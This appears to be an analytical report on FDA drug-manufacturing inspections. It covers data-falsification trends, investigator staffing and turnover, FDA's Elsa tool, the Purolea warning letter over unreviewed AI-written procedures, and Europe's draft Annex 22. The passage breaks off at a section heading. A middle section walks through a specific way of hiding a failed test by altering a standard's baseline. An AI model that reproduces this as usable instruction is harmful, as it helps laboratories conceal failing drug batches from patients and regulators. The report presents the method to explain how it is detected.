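Suppose FDA inspects 1,000 factories, 10 percent of them falsify records, and inspectors detect one case in five. They will cite 20 factories. If training raises the detection rate to 60 percent and the share of factories that falsify records falls by half, they will cite 30, so citations will rise by 50 percent even though fewer factories are falsifying records.

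FDA's drug inspections fell during the pandemic, from 1,671 in fiscal 2019 to 365 in fiscal 2021, and data integrity citations in warning letters also dropped. RAPS's *Remote inspections prompt drop in data integrity citations in FY2021* reports that Maan Abduldayem, an FDA officer, attributed the drop in citations to investigators' inability to visit factories. There is no reason to think that laboratories falsified fewer records while inspections were down.

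Percentages can also mislead. The share of inspections with FDA's most serious outcome, "official action indicated", rose from 13 percent in fiscal 2019 to 30 percent in fiscal 2021, but the number of such inspections fell from roughly 217 to 110. FDA had postponed most routine visits and kept more of those where it already suspected problems. When routine inspections resumed, the percentage returned to about its old level.

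For warning letters, the longest run of figures comes from IntuitionLabs, a software company that compiled several analysts' counts. Each count uses a different set of letters:

| Fiscal year | Share citing data integrity | Letters counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 80% | warning letters on drug manufacturing |
| 2018 | 57% | the same, without compounding pharmacies |
| 2025 | about 15% | all warning letters |

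The drop from 80 percent to 15 percent may overstate how much the problem has shrunk. Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), in *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*, count 303 letters about drugs and biologics in fiscal 2025, of which 135 followed an inspection. Another 143 concerned websites, labels or promotion, which regulators would not check for deleted chromatograms. If the 15 percent refers to all 303 letters, it comes to about 45, which would be about a third of the 135 inspection-based letters. That is still well below 80 percent, so there may have been a real decline, but the figures are not comparable enough to measure it.

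The total number of warning letters is an even worse guide to whether falsification fell. The law firm Reed Smith reports that drug warning letters rose from 167 in fiscal 2024 to 249 in fiscal 2025, while the number of inspections hardly changed. It attributes the increase largely to a crackdown on misleading advertising in September 2025.

Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. In a review of 85 letters from 2025 that IntuitionLabs cites, 60 percent of the letters to Indian sites mentioned data integrity, compared with 21 percent for China and 10 percent for the United States. Smith and Ham (2025), in slides from FDA, report that 13 percent of Indian factories had the most serious outcome at their latest inspection, the highest share of any region, though they caution that this may not reflect the quality of the drugs. But FDA also examines the countries differently. In fiscal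 2024, eight of thirteen warning letters to Chinese sites came from requests for records, according to RAPS, and such requests are a poor way to find a deleted test. Some of the gap between India and China may therefore reflect where inspectors went.

Pharma Manufacturing reports that members of Congress who examined FDA's foreign inspections complained in 2024 of "tremendous variation in inspection outcomes". If some of that variation comes from differences between inspectors, a country's figures also depend partly on whom FDA sent.

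A better measure would require equally skilled inspectors to visit a random sample of factories every year, without notice, and search the same kinds of records. FDA instead picks factories for routine inspection by risk, which is a sensible way to protect patients but means the results describe the factories it considers riskiest. There appears to be no published estimate of how common falsification was across the industry in any year.

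### How falsification adapted

The warning letters are better evidence of how people falsify records than of how often. Redica's excerpts begin with methods that need no knowledge of software. In 2010, inspectors at Nanjing Pharmaceutical Factory found that staff had scraped original entries off more than 30 production records, about 80 percent of those the inspectors reviewed, and that one operator had made a special tool to do the scraping.

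When inspectors began examining computers, they found that staff were using the software to falsify results. An analyst at Ipca Laboratories explained in 2016 that after a failed test, staff set the computer's clock back and reprocessed the data until it passed. Other laboratories invented results for samples that did not exist. At Emcure Pharmaceuticals, also in 2016, records of air tests in a sterile filling area reported no microbes, but video showed that nobody had taken the samples. An audit trail of the results could not have revealed this, because the false result was the original entry rather than a change to an earlier one.

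The newer falsification methods that McDowall described in 2025, such as short trial runs and invented instrument failures, can look like ordinary laboratory work because instruments sometimes fail.

One ingenious method of falsification exploits a safeguard called the system suitability test. Before relying on a run, the laboratory injects a standard solution several times to check that the instrument gives consistent results. If the test fails, FDA's guidance allows the laboratory to discard the whole run, including any bad results in it.

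For example, suppose five injections of the standard give peak areas of 1,000, 1,002, 998, 1,001 and 999. Their relative standard deviation is about 0.2 percent, below the 2 percent limit, so the instrument is working well. A tablet in the same run then fails. The analyst moves the baseline under the last standard peak, which cuts its area by 6 percent, to 939. This raises the deviation to about 2.8 percent, and the standard fails its check. The analyst discards the run for that approved reason, so the tablet's failure never becomes an out-of-specification result.

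A reviewer who looks only at changes to sample results would miss this, because the analyst never touched the sample. McDowall advises checking that the analyst drew the baselines the same way throughout the run, including those for the standards. The advice is sound, but it adds to the reviewer's work and works only if the laboratory shows reviewers the runs it has discarded.

These changes suggest that inspection and enforcement had some effect. People would not bother to fake a failed instrument check if they could still delete a file unnoticed. But the subtle methods may be old, and inspectors may have only recently learned to detect them. Able's analysts were already swapping vials and altering sample weights before 2005.

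### What laboratories learned

Twenty years after the Able inspection, McDowall wrote that regulated laboratories had learned "very little" from it. He cited warning letters from March and April 2025 to International Laboratories Corporation and Mentha & Allied Products. Together, the letters described analysts who could delete records and change the time on their computers, and managers who bore responsibility for falsified data. *Data integrity is 'biggest issue' for drug, API firms during inspections* (Craven, 2024) reports that an FDA official told a conference in 2024 that data integrity was the biggest issue investigators identified in the field.

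McDowall thinks falsification at unethical companies has only become less obvious. In the same column, he credits many companies, particularly the larger ones, with closing their gaps.

The two judgments could both be right if most large companies have improved while others hide their failures more carefully. Warning letters would then make the industry look worse than it is, because they describe only the companies where FDA found serious trouble. Large companies can still have serious problems, though. Teva, one of the largest generic companies, received a warning letter in 2016 over a plant where analysts could delete data and nobody had yet reviewed the audit trails.

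Large companies also buy testing from outside laboratories. In June 2026, FDA warned about outside testing facilities that falsify drug data, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. A company that secures its own chromatography software can still include a contractor's fabricated result in its application.

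## Recruiting, training and keeping inspectors

Surprise visits and audits of laboratory software need people who can travel to a factory and know what to look for. FDA has just over 200 drug investigators and a list of more than 4,600 factories. It already has a method for finding falsification and strong legal powers, so the supply of experienced investigators is probably the main limit on how much it finds.

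### How an investigator qualifies

FDA starts all new drug investigators in a general pool based in the United States, and at first they inspect only US factories. GAO, which examined this workforce in November 2024, reports that FDA aims for new hires to inspect US factories alone within 18 months. They typically need two to three years of experience before they can inspect a foreign factory alone.

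Only people with foreign experience can join the two specialist groups. One is a cadre based in the United States that concentrates on foreign inspections. The other group's investigators live in India or China, usually for two years at a time. Security and medical clearances for the overseas posts can take another 9 to 12 months, so a new FDA hire would probably need at least three or four years to reach the China office.

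Much of the training happens on the job, beside a senior investigator who would otherwise be inspecting more factories. Since February 2022, new investigators have been able to volunteer for a foreign inspection with a senior colleague before they qualify to go alone. In focus groups, staff asked for more hands-on training and more consistent teaching across trainers. FDA expected training to remain difficult because it had few senior investigators to teach and planned to cut the training budget.

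### As many leave as arrive

| Group | Posts in June 2024 | Vacant in November 2021 | Vacant in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pool | about 230 | 20 | 37 |
| Foreign cadre | 21 | 10 | 3 |
| India office | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| China office | 9 | 4 | 7 |

The general pool matters most, even abroad, because it carried out about 72 percent of foreign inspections in 2019. Its vacancy rate rose from 9 to 16 percent between October 2021 and June 2024, even though FDA hired 105 investigators into the pool and lost the same number. Part of the rise may come from the cadre, whose posts FDA used to count within the pool and now counts separately.

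Of the 105 investigators who left the role, 61 percent took other jobs at FDA, 29 percent left the agency and 10 percent retired. When an investigator moves to a desk job reviewing applications, FDA keeps some of the skill but has one fewer person who can open a laboratory's software on site.

Turnover in the pool was 22 percent in both fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023, more than twice the rate for the inspection office as a whole. A simple model shows what this does to experience. If the pool stays the same size and everyone is equally likely to leave, then after some years:

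share with less than *t* years' experience = 1 − (1 − yearly turnover)ᵗ

| Yearly turnover | Less than 2 years | Less than 3 years | Less than 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 39% | 53% | 71% |
| 11% | 21% | 30% | 44% |

The real figures are close to those in the first row of the table. In mid-2024, 36 percent of the investigator pool lacked the experience to inspect a foreign factory alone, and FDA had hired about 63 percent of its investigators within the previous five years. Hiring faster would fill empty posts but temporarily lower investigators' average experience. Halving turnover would cut the share with less than three years' experience from 53 to 30 percent and reduce the number of recruits FDA needs.

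### How often FDA sees a factory

FDA carried out 1,065 drug inspections in fiscal 2023, 36 percent fewer than the 1,671 in fiscal 2019. Officials attributed the shortfall partly to having fewer investigators and partly to their inexperience. Dividing the number of factories by the number of inspections gives the average time between visits:

| Location | Factories, January 2024 | Inspections, fiscal 2023 | Average years between visits |
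|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,980 | 444 | 4.5 |
| India | 592 | 212 | 2.8 |
| China | 487 | 90 | 5.4 |
| Germany | 195 | 20 | 9.8 |
| All countries | 4,743 | 1,065 | 4.5 |

In fiscal 2019, when the list had about 4,200 factories, the average gap between inspections was 2.5 years. The German figure is less worrying than it looks because FDA can use German inspectors' reports instead of making its own visits. But FDA returns often to factories it considers risky, so others wait much longer than the 4.5-year average. The pandemic also increased the number of factories that FDA had never inspected or had not inspected for five years. If a laboratory hides a failing result soon after a visit, patients may have taken the whole batch before the next inspection.

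Fiscal 2024 was somewhat better. GMP Publishing's *FDA* reports 972 quality inspections, up 27 percent from the year before, and 198 inspections under agreements with foreign regulators. Together, these amount to at most 1,170 checks for 4,619 factories, or about one per factory every four years. This count is narrower than GAO's, so the two should not be read as one series. FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* gives 989 inspections for fiscal 2024 and a comparable figure of more than 1,300 for fiscal 2019.

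*FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Ivy Sweeney, deputy director of the office that inspects drug factories, said in March 2026 that FDA had not been able to make routine visits every two years because it was concentrating on the riskiest sites.

### Why investigators leave

FDA officials told GAO that travel is the biggest reason. Investigators spend 25 to 75 percent of their time away. On one trip to China, an investigator left home on a Thursday and spent 41 hours in transit to start work on Monday. One investigator described being assaulted on a foreign trip. FDA had no authority to provide medical evacuation insurance, so an investigator who fell seriously ill abroad might have to pay for the evacuation.

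The agreements with European regulators have made this worse in one respect. FDA now needs fewer trips to Europe, so a larger share of the remaining trips are to India and China, and these take longer and are harder on inspectors.

Investigators' work cuts into their personal time. An investigator on a three-week trip to three factories may have to file the first report before the trip ends. Even inside the United States, an investigator may get two days' notice of a trip. Since the pandemic, many competing jobs have also offered remote work.

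Officials say pay is the other main reason investigators leave, but it seems to matter less than travel. Among investigators who moved to other FDA centers between October 2021 and February 2024, at least 29 percent got a raise, which averaged 30 percent. At least 42 percent moved for the same salary, many apparently just to travel less.

FDA has been moving investigators to a pay system with higher ceilings. In the Washington region in January 2024, a senior investigator at one common grade could earn up to $164,260 under the new system, only 7 percent more than the old maximum of $153,354. The minimum is the same under both systems, and investigators do not automatically get a raise when they move to the new one.

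Officials also discussed reducing foreign travel and temporarily moving some investigators to jobs that didn't require it. They made no plans to do either, because fewer trips would mean fewer inspections, and the inspection office would miss the goals that FDA's drug center sets for it. GAO objected that FDA was already missing its goals because experienced people kept leaving.

GAO has the better argument over several years. But if FDA cuts everyone's foreign travel by a tenth, it loses inspections immediately and benefits only two or three years later, when people who would have quit are inspecting foreign factories alone and training others. A manager with a target for this year has little reason to cut travel.

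### The 2025 cuts

In April 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, laid off more than 3,500 FDA employees, about 15 percent of the agency. The layoffs spared investigators, but CBS News' *FDA planning for fewer food and drug inspections due to layoffs* reported that the inspection office lost about 170 support workers, including its whole travel division, which booked flights and worked with the State Department to find translators. A new government-wide $1 limit on spending cards added to delays, and managers asked investigators to plan their inspections a month ahead.

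A veteran drug inspector told ProPublica that nearly 70 of the people who lost their jobs had helped arrange travel, budgets and translators, and that only about a third had come back. Managers were handling visas themselves, and inspections had slowed. The health department denied that the cuts had affected inspections. Steven Lynn, a former head of FDA's manufacturing quality office, called the decision "penny wise and pound foolish" in an interview for *Sources* (Eglovitch, 2025).

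FDA did more inspections in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024. Reed Smith counts 694 more, an increase of about 4 percent based on FDA's 2025 total of more than 17,000. But the total includes food, medical devices and other products, and it can rise even while the inspections that need the most travel fall. ProPublica found in federal data that foreign food inspections dropped to historic lows in 2025.

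Inspections by FDA's India and China offices also appear to have slowed. The India office made 139 inspections in fiscal 2025 and 76 in the part of fiscal 2026 covered by figures FDA reported in early August. The China office made 192 and 114 in the same periods. If the 2026 figures cover ten months, each office's monthly rate fell by about 30 percent from the year before. The cuts may not be the cause, because both offices had switched largely to unannounced visits, which can require two investigators.

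### Staffing and reorganization in 2026

FDA has been hiring, but its drug inspectorate has hardly grown. GAO's figures imply that about 211 people worked in the pool and the cadre in June 2024. In October 2025, Sweeney gave a preliminary total of 210 investigators, 87 of them funded by fees from generic drug makers. By March 2026 the number was just over 200, and she expected to add 45 or more over the next year or so.

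If turnover is still 22 percent, about 44 of 200 investigators will leave in a year, so 45 recruits would do little more than replace them. To grow by 45, FDA would have to hire nearly 90 people that year, and it hired only 35 a year from 2022 to 2024. Two inspectors told ProPublica that the agency needs another 100 to 200 experienced investigators. It cannot simply hire them, because its higher investigator grades require experience at FDA.

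FDA as a whole is also short of staff. In *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, Bilodeau (2026) reported in November that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies. Nathan Downing, a lawyer interviewed for the article, expected the staffing problems to continue in the near term.

In August 2026, two senior officials explained how FDA was reorganizing its inspections. A new Inspectional Affairs Council brings together leaders of the inspection office and the centers for drugs, devices and other products. The centers will set priorities and supply technical experts, while the inspection office plans the visits and collects the evidence. The agency also wants to use more structured training so that new inspectors become fully certified sooner.

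The council could help with the problem GAO identified by agreeing to fewer inspections in order to keep experienced staff. The inspection office could not cut travel on its own without missing the drug center's goals, but both now sit on the council. The officials did not announce a target for turnover or travel. FDA told GAO in March 2026 that it was looking for ways to reduce the burden on each investigator, but GAO still lists its recommendation as open.

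The officials insisted that the new model is "not a move to generalists", but they want investigators able to work in different product areas when needed. That flexibility would help FDA cover absences, but investigators who spend part of the year in food plants could become less practiced at searching chromatography software.

### Choosing targets with Elsa

In June 2025, FDA gave its staff Elsa, a large language model tool for reading, writing and summarizing. FDA announced that it was already using Elsa to identify high-priority inspection targets, but Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025) reported that this use would begin soon and that FDA had not specified which kind of inspections it meant.

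FDA already has a statistical model that ranks factories by risk. A language model could plausibly add to it by reading complaints, recall notices and old inspection reports, which are hard to reduce to a score. The agency has not explained publicly how Elsa's suggestions fit into the ranking. In May 2026 it released Elsa 4.0 and connected it to a platform that combines 40 sources of data, so staff no longer have to upload each document. Sidley's *FDA’s Elsa at Eleven Months* reports FDA as saying that staff verify the inputs, the analysis and the use of the results.

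Much of the criticism of Elsa, FDA's AI tool, dates from its first weeks. Anthony Lee, who leads a union chapter covering 9,000 FDA workers, told Law360 that few people were using the tool yet and that nobody had explained what would keep it from being biased. Employees soon complained that it was "clunky" and made things up (Shryock, 2025, *FDA’s new AI tool “Elsa” faces accuracy concerns despite commissioner’s high hopes*). After CNN reported similar complaints, the health department replied that some of CNN's sources had never used the current version. FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, conceded that Elsa could hallucinate, according to Futurism.

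These complaints are a poor guide to Elsa in late 2026 because language models have improved greatly since then. They also provide little evidence about whether Elsa picks the right factories, and FDA does not appear to have published accuracy figures for that task.

Such figures would be easy to misread, because investigators may search harder when they know that a factory is under suspicion. If they visited 100 factories that Elsa had flagged and found serious problems at 25, the rate would be higher than the 13 percent of inspections that had FDA's most serious outcome in fiscal 2019, but the harder search could explain some of the difference. A fairer test would mix flagged factories with randomly chosen ones and not tell the investigators which were which.

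### One-day inspections

Wrongly calling a factory risky wastes a visit, but fraud can go undiscovered for years at a factory wrongly called safe. FDA took on more risk of missing fraud in April 2026, when it began testing one-day "inspectional assessments". Bloomberg Law's *FDA Launches Pilot for Single Day Drug Facility Screenings* (2026) reported that Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, described them as screening visits to factories "that our AI is identifying as low risk". In its own announcement, the agency mentioned selecting factories by product type, past inspection results and the nature of the operation, but did not mention AI.

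FDA had completed about 46 of these visits by late April, across food, medical products and clinical research (FDA, 2026). In most of them, investigators found nothing that required action. Investigators can stay longer if they see a problem, and some did. FDA excludes higher-risk and more complex factories, and it was still working out how to measure the pilot's success.

A high share of clean results could mean that FDA chose safe factories, or that one day was too short to find much. To find out, FDA could send a full team to a random sample of the factories that passed.

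One day is enough to confirm that a factory exists and makes what it has registered. It is much less likely to expose a well-hidden deletion, given that four inspectors who already distrusted Able's records spent 29 days there. The pilot also includes foreign sites (Richardson and Snow, 2026, *One Day at a Time*), where a short visit saves less. An investigator who has traveled for 41 hours saves little by leaving after a day unless there are other factories to visit nearby.

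### Substitutes for a visit

| Substitute | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ranking | Nothing directly, but it directs visits to factories with known warning signs | A factory whose good history rests on false records |
| Remote records review | Missing tests, poor procedures, factories that do not supply the US market | Deleted results and files that the company leaves out |
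| Remote video evaluation | Visible problems with equipment and buildings, and problems in records shown on screen | Anything the company keeps off camera |
| Foreign regulator's report | Problems that trained inspectors found on site | Records they did not search and production lines they did not visit |

Remote records reviews work well for narrow questions. FDA sent about 700 requests to makers of hand sanitizer after some products turned out to contain toxic methanol, and could issue warning letters and import alerts without visiting the factories. It sent more than 500 other requests to find out whether factories needed an inspection, and removed more than 200 factories from its list, for example because they made no drugs for the United States.

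Remote record reviews save little labor when they replace a full inspection. GAO found that they take about as long as on-site work and usually take up the same investigators' time, though nobody has to travel. Companies sometimes sent the wrong documents, or far too many. All ten current and former investigators GAO interviewed preferred to inspect in person except in limited circumstances.

The FDA used live video only nine times from fiscal 2021 through 2023. It could not require a company to take part. If someone refused to point the camera at a piece of equipment, the agency could not take the action it could take after a similar refusal during an in-person visit. Two foreign regulators also missed being able to see whether staff looked nervous.

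Reports from foreign regulators are the closest substitute for an FDA inspection because an inspector has been inside the factory. In fiscal 2023, FDA used almost 200 European reports on European factories in place of its own inspections. For factories in other countries, such as India and China, it used about 30 European reports in fiscal 2021 but fewer than five in 2023, because European inspectors were traveling less. Some Indian and Chinese companies make drugs for Europe and the United States in separate buildings. The factory pays for a European inspection, and that payment may not cover inspecting the building that supplies the United States.

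Comparable head counts for the British and EU inspectorates are hard to find, but the two differ in how much they rely on other regulators' inspections. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and New Zealand use other regulators' findings in most of their decisions about foreign factories, partly because they have few inspectors. EU countries share reports where they can but still rely heavily on their own foreign visits. FDA officials say their agency inspects more in India and China than any other regulator does, so a shortage of experienced American investigators also leaves other countries with fewer reports to use.

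## The first cases of AI-generated records in drug manufacturing

FDA inspectors came across AI-generated manufacturing documents in October 2025, during a three-day inspection of Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan. The company made homeopathic drugs, including products sold for shingles and genital herpes. FDA's April 2 warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), describes insects, leaves and filth in the building, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea had released its products without testing them for microbes, and had relied on its suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable.

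The owner told the investigators that the company used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its specifications, which list the tests a drug must pass and the limits for each. They had also written its procedures and its master production or control records, which set out the ingredients and steps for every batch.

All of these documents are instructions. FDA did not accuse Purolea of falsifying records of what happened on a particular day, such as chromatograms or completed batch records. But a mistake in the instructions can do more damage than one false result, because staff repeat it in every batch.

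The investigators also found that Purolea had sold its drugs without process validation, the work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specifications. The owner replied that the company had not known about this requirement because the AI agent never told it. FDA blacked out the agent's name.

### An old rule and a human signature

FDA based the AI citation on 21 CFR 211.22(c). The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* explains that this rule requires the quality unit to review and approve all procedures and specifications. The rule applies no matter who or what wrote the document, so FDA needed no new law, just as it had needed none to demand audit trail reviews. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) stresses that the agency does not prohibit AI in CGMP work.

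Purolea had already stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI, an authorized person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. Read literally, this requirement is broader than the rule, because it would cover an agent's answer to a question as well as a finished procedure.

A signature would have helped little at Purolea, where the quality unit was not reviewing batch records before release. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Kalie Richardson, a lawyer who thought that nobody at the company knew enough to recognize when the AI was wrong. A reviewer who has learned the rules from the AI will not notice a rule that it left out. FDA also advised Purolea to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, which would do more than a signature to fix this lack of knowledge.

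FDA cited the company for failing to check the documents. That failure would have been a violation even if the agents had written everything correctly. Richardson described the documents as completely inaccurate, which may be true, but FDA's letter does not identify any errors in them.

Richardson also pointed out that FDA concentrated on what the agents produced and not on what went into them. The letter does not mention what the owner asked. The agent may have answered a good question badly, or the owner may never have asked what the company had to do before selling a drug. A saved conversation could show which happened. It is the closest thing an AI-written procedure has to raw data, but FDA's remedy does not require companies to keep it.

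### Searching for other cases

FDA's warning letter to Purolea was the fourth to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*. *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance*, a blog post by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that earlier letters were about whether an AI system was itself a medical device under FDA's authority. Manufacturing Chemist and other trade publications describe Purolea as the first case of FDA citing AI misuse as a CGMP violation, though The FDA Group says only that it knows of no earlier case.

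No further case appears to have come to light by early December 2026. Around the start of December, RAPS's *FDA warns three drugmakers for GMP issues* summarized new letters to companies in China, India and the United States. It listed failures in testing, record-keeping and corrective action, but nothing about AI. Later cases may also be hard to find by keyword because, under a presidential order, federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026).

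The lack of other cases is weak evidence that other companies check their AI-written documents, because a written procedure looks much the same whether a person or an AI system drafted it. FDA learned about Purolea's AI agents when the owner mentioned them.

### Plausible but wrong

The investigators at Purolea could see that tests were missing, and the owner told them about the AI. The case is therefore not evidence that they could have found an error in a document that looked correct.

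Suppose an AI agent writes a specification for a suppository and sets the limit for unknown impurities at 0.5 percent instead of 0.2 percent. A batch with 0.32 percent then passes when it should have failed. The chromatogram is genuine, nobody has moved a baseline or deleted a run, and the audit trail shows nothing unusual, so the result has both factual and contextual integrity. To catch the error, an inspector would have to know the right limit or ask how the company chose its own.

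Asa Waldstein, a compliance consultant quoted by NutraIngredients, says staff should be able to defend the "what and why" of a document that AI helped write. An inspector could test this by asking an employee to justify the 0.5 percent limit. An employee who merely accepted the agent's draft would struggle to answer, and so would one who copied the limit from another company's procedure. The inspector would want to know about either problem.

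A European drug company discovered errors of this kind in its own AI system. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, describes the case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The company had built a tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from normal procedure during manufacturing. The tool read a description of the event, asked the employee who reported it a few questions, and proposed a rating. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all.

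A periodic review then compared the tool's ratings across sites. At one site, the tool had rated every deviation medium or low risk, though some should have been rated high. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site packaged them. It gave lower ratings to deviations that lacked words from its training data, such as "sterile".

A calculation shows why the people approving the ratings missed this. Suppose 5 percent of the site's deviations were really high risk and occurred independently. The chance of seeing none in ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so ten medium and low ratings in a row would look normal. The chance of seeing none in 100 is only about 0.6 percent.

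This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client. But it matters for FDA's remedy, because people at the company were already reviewing and approving every output, and the errors still got through. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on.

### What the draft Annex 22 would require

European regulators proposed rules for such systems in July 2025, three months before the Purolea inspection. The six-page draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, would apply to AI models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. FDA and the British regulator took part in the drafting as observers, according to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026).

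For critical work, the draft would allow only models that are static (they do not learn during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). This would rule out large language models for such work. Companies could still use them for non-critical work if a qualified person took responsibility for checking that the output was suitable.

An invented example shows how the main controls work. A company wants a camera system to reject damaged tablets. An expert in the process first describes the system's task, including rare kinds of damage, and sets the scores that it must reach. The company then tests the system on 1,000 tablets:

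| Tablets in the test | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 90 chipped | 90 | 0 |
| 10 cracked | 6 | 4 |
| 900 undamaged | 18 | 882 |

The system rejects 96 of the 100 damaged tablets, so its sensitivity is 96 percent. It accepts 882 of the 900 good ones, so its specificity is 98 percent. Accuracy alone would be a poor measure, because a system that accepted every tablet would still be right 90 percent of the time.

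The 96 percent figure also obscures the system's weakness on cracked tablets, of which it catches only 60 percent. The draft therefore calls for companies to divide the test data into subgroups where relevant and to include enough examples of each. Ten cracked tablets are too few, because if the system catches six of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

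The system must also do at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 97 percent of damaged tablets, a system that catches 96 percent is not good enough. Drapeau points out that most companies have never measured how often their staff make mistakes, so they would have to do that first.

Test data must be independent, meaning that nobody has used them to develop or train the model. If the company sets data aside for testing, the developers must never have had access to them, and the software must log who opens or changes them. The company must also record how many times it has used the data and justify leaving any out. These rules address the same problem as the limits on retesting in the Barr case. A developer who can keep adjusting a model and testing it on the same tablets will eventually get a pass, even if the model is no better at judging new ones.

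During testing, the system should also record which features of the input led to each decision, so that a reviewer can check that they make sense. For Bhandari's tool, such a record might have revealed how much its decisions depended on the word "sterile". Once a model is in use, the company must regularly check that the inputs still resemble those it was designed for. Deviations recorded at a packaging site would not have resembled the inputs Bhandari's tool was designed for.

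The draft also suggests a confidence threshold. A camera system can reject a tablet if it is 99 percent confident that the tablet is cracked, but if it is only 55 percent confident, it might mark the tablet "undecided" and leave the decision to a person.

A company may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it must then define that person's responsibility, monitor their training and consistency, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output. Bhandari considers relying on human review the harder option, because most teams have far more practice testing software than showing that people review consistently.

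### The dispute over language models

The draft drew about 1,300 comments. Paris reports from an EMA official's talk in April 2026 that many stakeholders objected to a categorical ban on a technology and wanted the rules to depend on how a company uses and controls it. Drapeau adds that drug companies already manage variable processes, including tests on living cells and all human work, by setting limits, training staff and monitoring results.

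But Drapeau also identifies four controls in the draft that are difficult to apply to a language model run by an outside vendor:

| Control | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Independent test data | The company cannot inspect the training data, so it cannot show that its test cases were absent from them |
| Record of what drove a decision | The model can write a convincing explanation that does not match how it reached the answer |
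| Confidence threshold | The model can assign a high probability to a false statement |
| Control over changes | The vendor can alter the model without the company noticing |

These are better reasons for caution than the variation in a model's answers, because a model that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong. Two of the difficulties have at least partial solutions. The draft lets a company collect its test data after training, so it could use its own recent deviations, although very similar documents might still be in the training data. The company could also run a downloadable model on its own servers, where no vendor can change it. The problems with explanations and confidence are harder to avoid.

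EMA has been reconsidering the ban. It held a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026. The first day was public and for outside experts, and the second was closed and for the drafting group. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked how reliably guardrails (technical safeguards) can prevent or detect invented data. It also asked whether some critical decisions are too risky even with both guardrails and human oversight. The agency is preparing a report on the experts' advice. Annex 22 is still a draft, and the published version excludes language models from critical work.

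The outcome could matter to companies that use AI as Purolea did. FDA lets an AI agent draft a specification if the quality unit checks it. The European draft could forbid this, because a specification directly affects product quality. A company might reply that the approved document has the direct effect, not the model. The draft does not settle the question. It does not mention agents, as Drapeau notes, so companies have to work out from its other definitions whether it covers agents.

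### FDA's guidance on AI in applications

FDA has taken a different approach to AI in drug applications. In January 2025 it issued a draft called *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, which proposes a seven-step process for judging whether a model's output is credible enough for a specific job, given the risk (Faegre Drinker, 2025). For example, a company using a model to predict how long a tablet will last in storage would need stronger evidence for the model if the prediction replaced real stability tests than if it supplemented them.

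FDA and EMA followed this in January 2026 with ten joint principles on AI in drug development (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). FDA's 2025 guidance was still a draft in November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *Your Quality Team Is Already Using AI To Draft Compliance Documents*. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that changes in FDA's leadership have made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain.

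### Has guidance come sooner this time?

FDA cited Able in 2005 for not reviewing audit trails but didn't publish final guidance on the subject until thirteen years later. Hubmayr's *What You're Not Told by AI—and the Consequences* describes the opposite order for AI, a move "from guidance to enforcement". That order fits Europe better than the United States. European regulators published Annex 22 before any known citation, though only as a draft. FDA's earlier guidance was also a draft, and it covered AI used to support the agency's decisions about drugs. FDA's most specific instructions for a factory that uses AI to write its procedures are in the Purolea letter, so the citation again came first.

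Unlike the Form 483 given to Able, the letter includes a clear instruction. But it doesn't specify how thorough a review has to be, much as the old rules didn't specify how often to read an audit trail. Thoroughness affects how many reviewers a company needs. Suppose it takes two hours to check a procedure. An agent that drafts one in ten minutes could produce 48 in an eight-hour day, and checking them all in a day would take twelve reviewers. A company with only one reviewer would have to slow the agent down or check less carefully.

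Inspectors will also need some new knowledge, and EMA's planned training includes Annex 22. They will have to recognize when a model scores well overall but poorly on a subgroup, or when it is being used on kinds of input it was never tested on. FDA staff can already use the language model Elsa in their own work, but auditing a language model is a different task.

Some of the inspectors' old skills should carry over to AI. At Ranbaxy, inspectors compared signatures on cleaning records with the guards' log at the gate. At a company that uses an AI model, they could compare the access log for the test data with the model's training dates. If a developer opened the test data before training ended, the model's score may be worthless.

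## How well people and AI systems can check AI-generated work today

Companies that build AI systems rely on AI-generated work far more heavily than Purolea did, and someone has to check that work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision.

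How hard it is to check AI-generated work depends on the kind of work. A computer can check a mathematical proof, run a program against a set of tests, or compare a calculated number with a known answer. No such check exists for a research plan, a factory procedure or a safety case (a written argument that a system is safe enough to use). An expert has to read these and form an opinion, and experts often disagree.

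### Proofs that a computer checks

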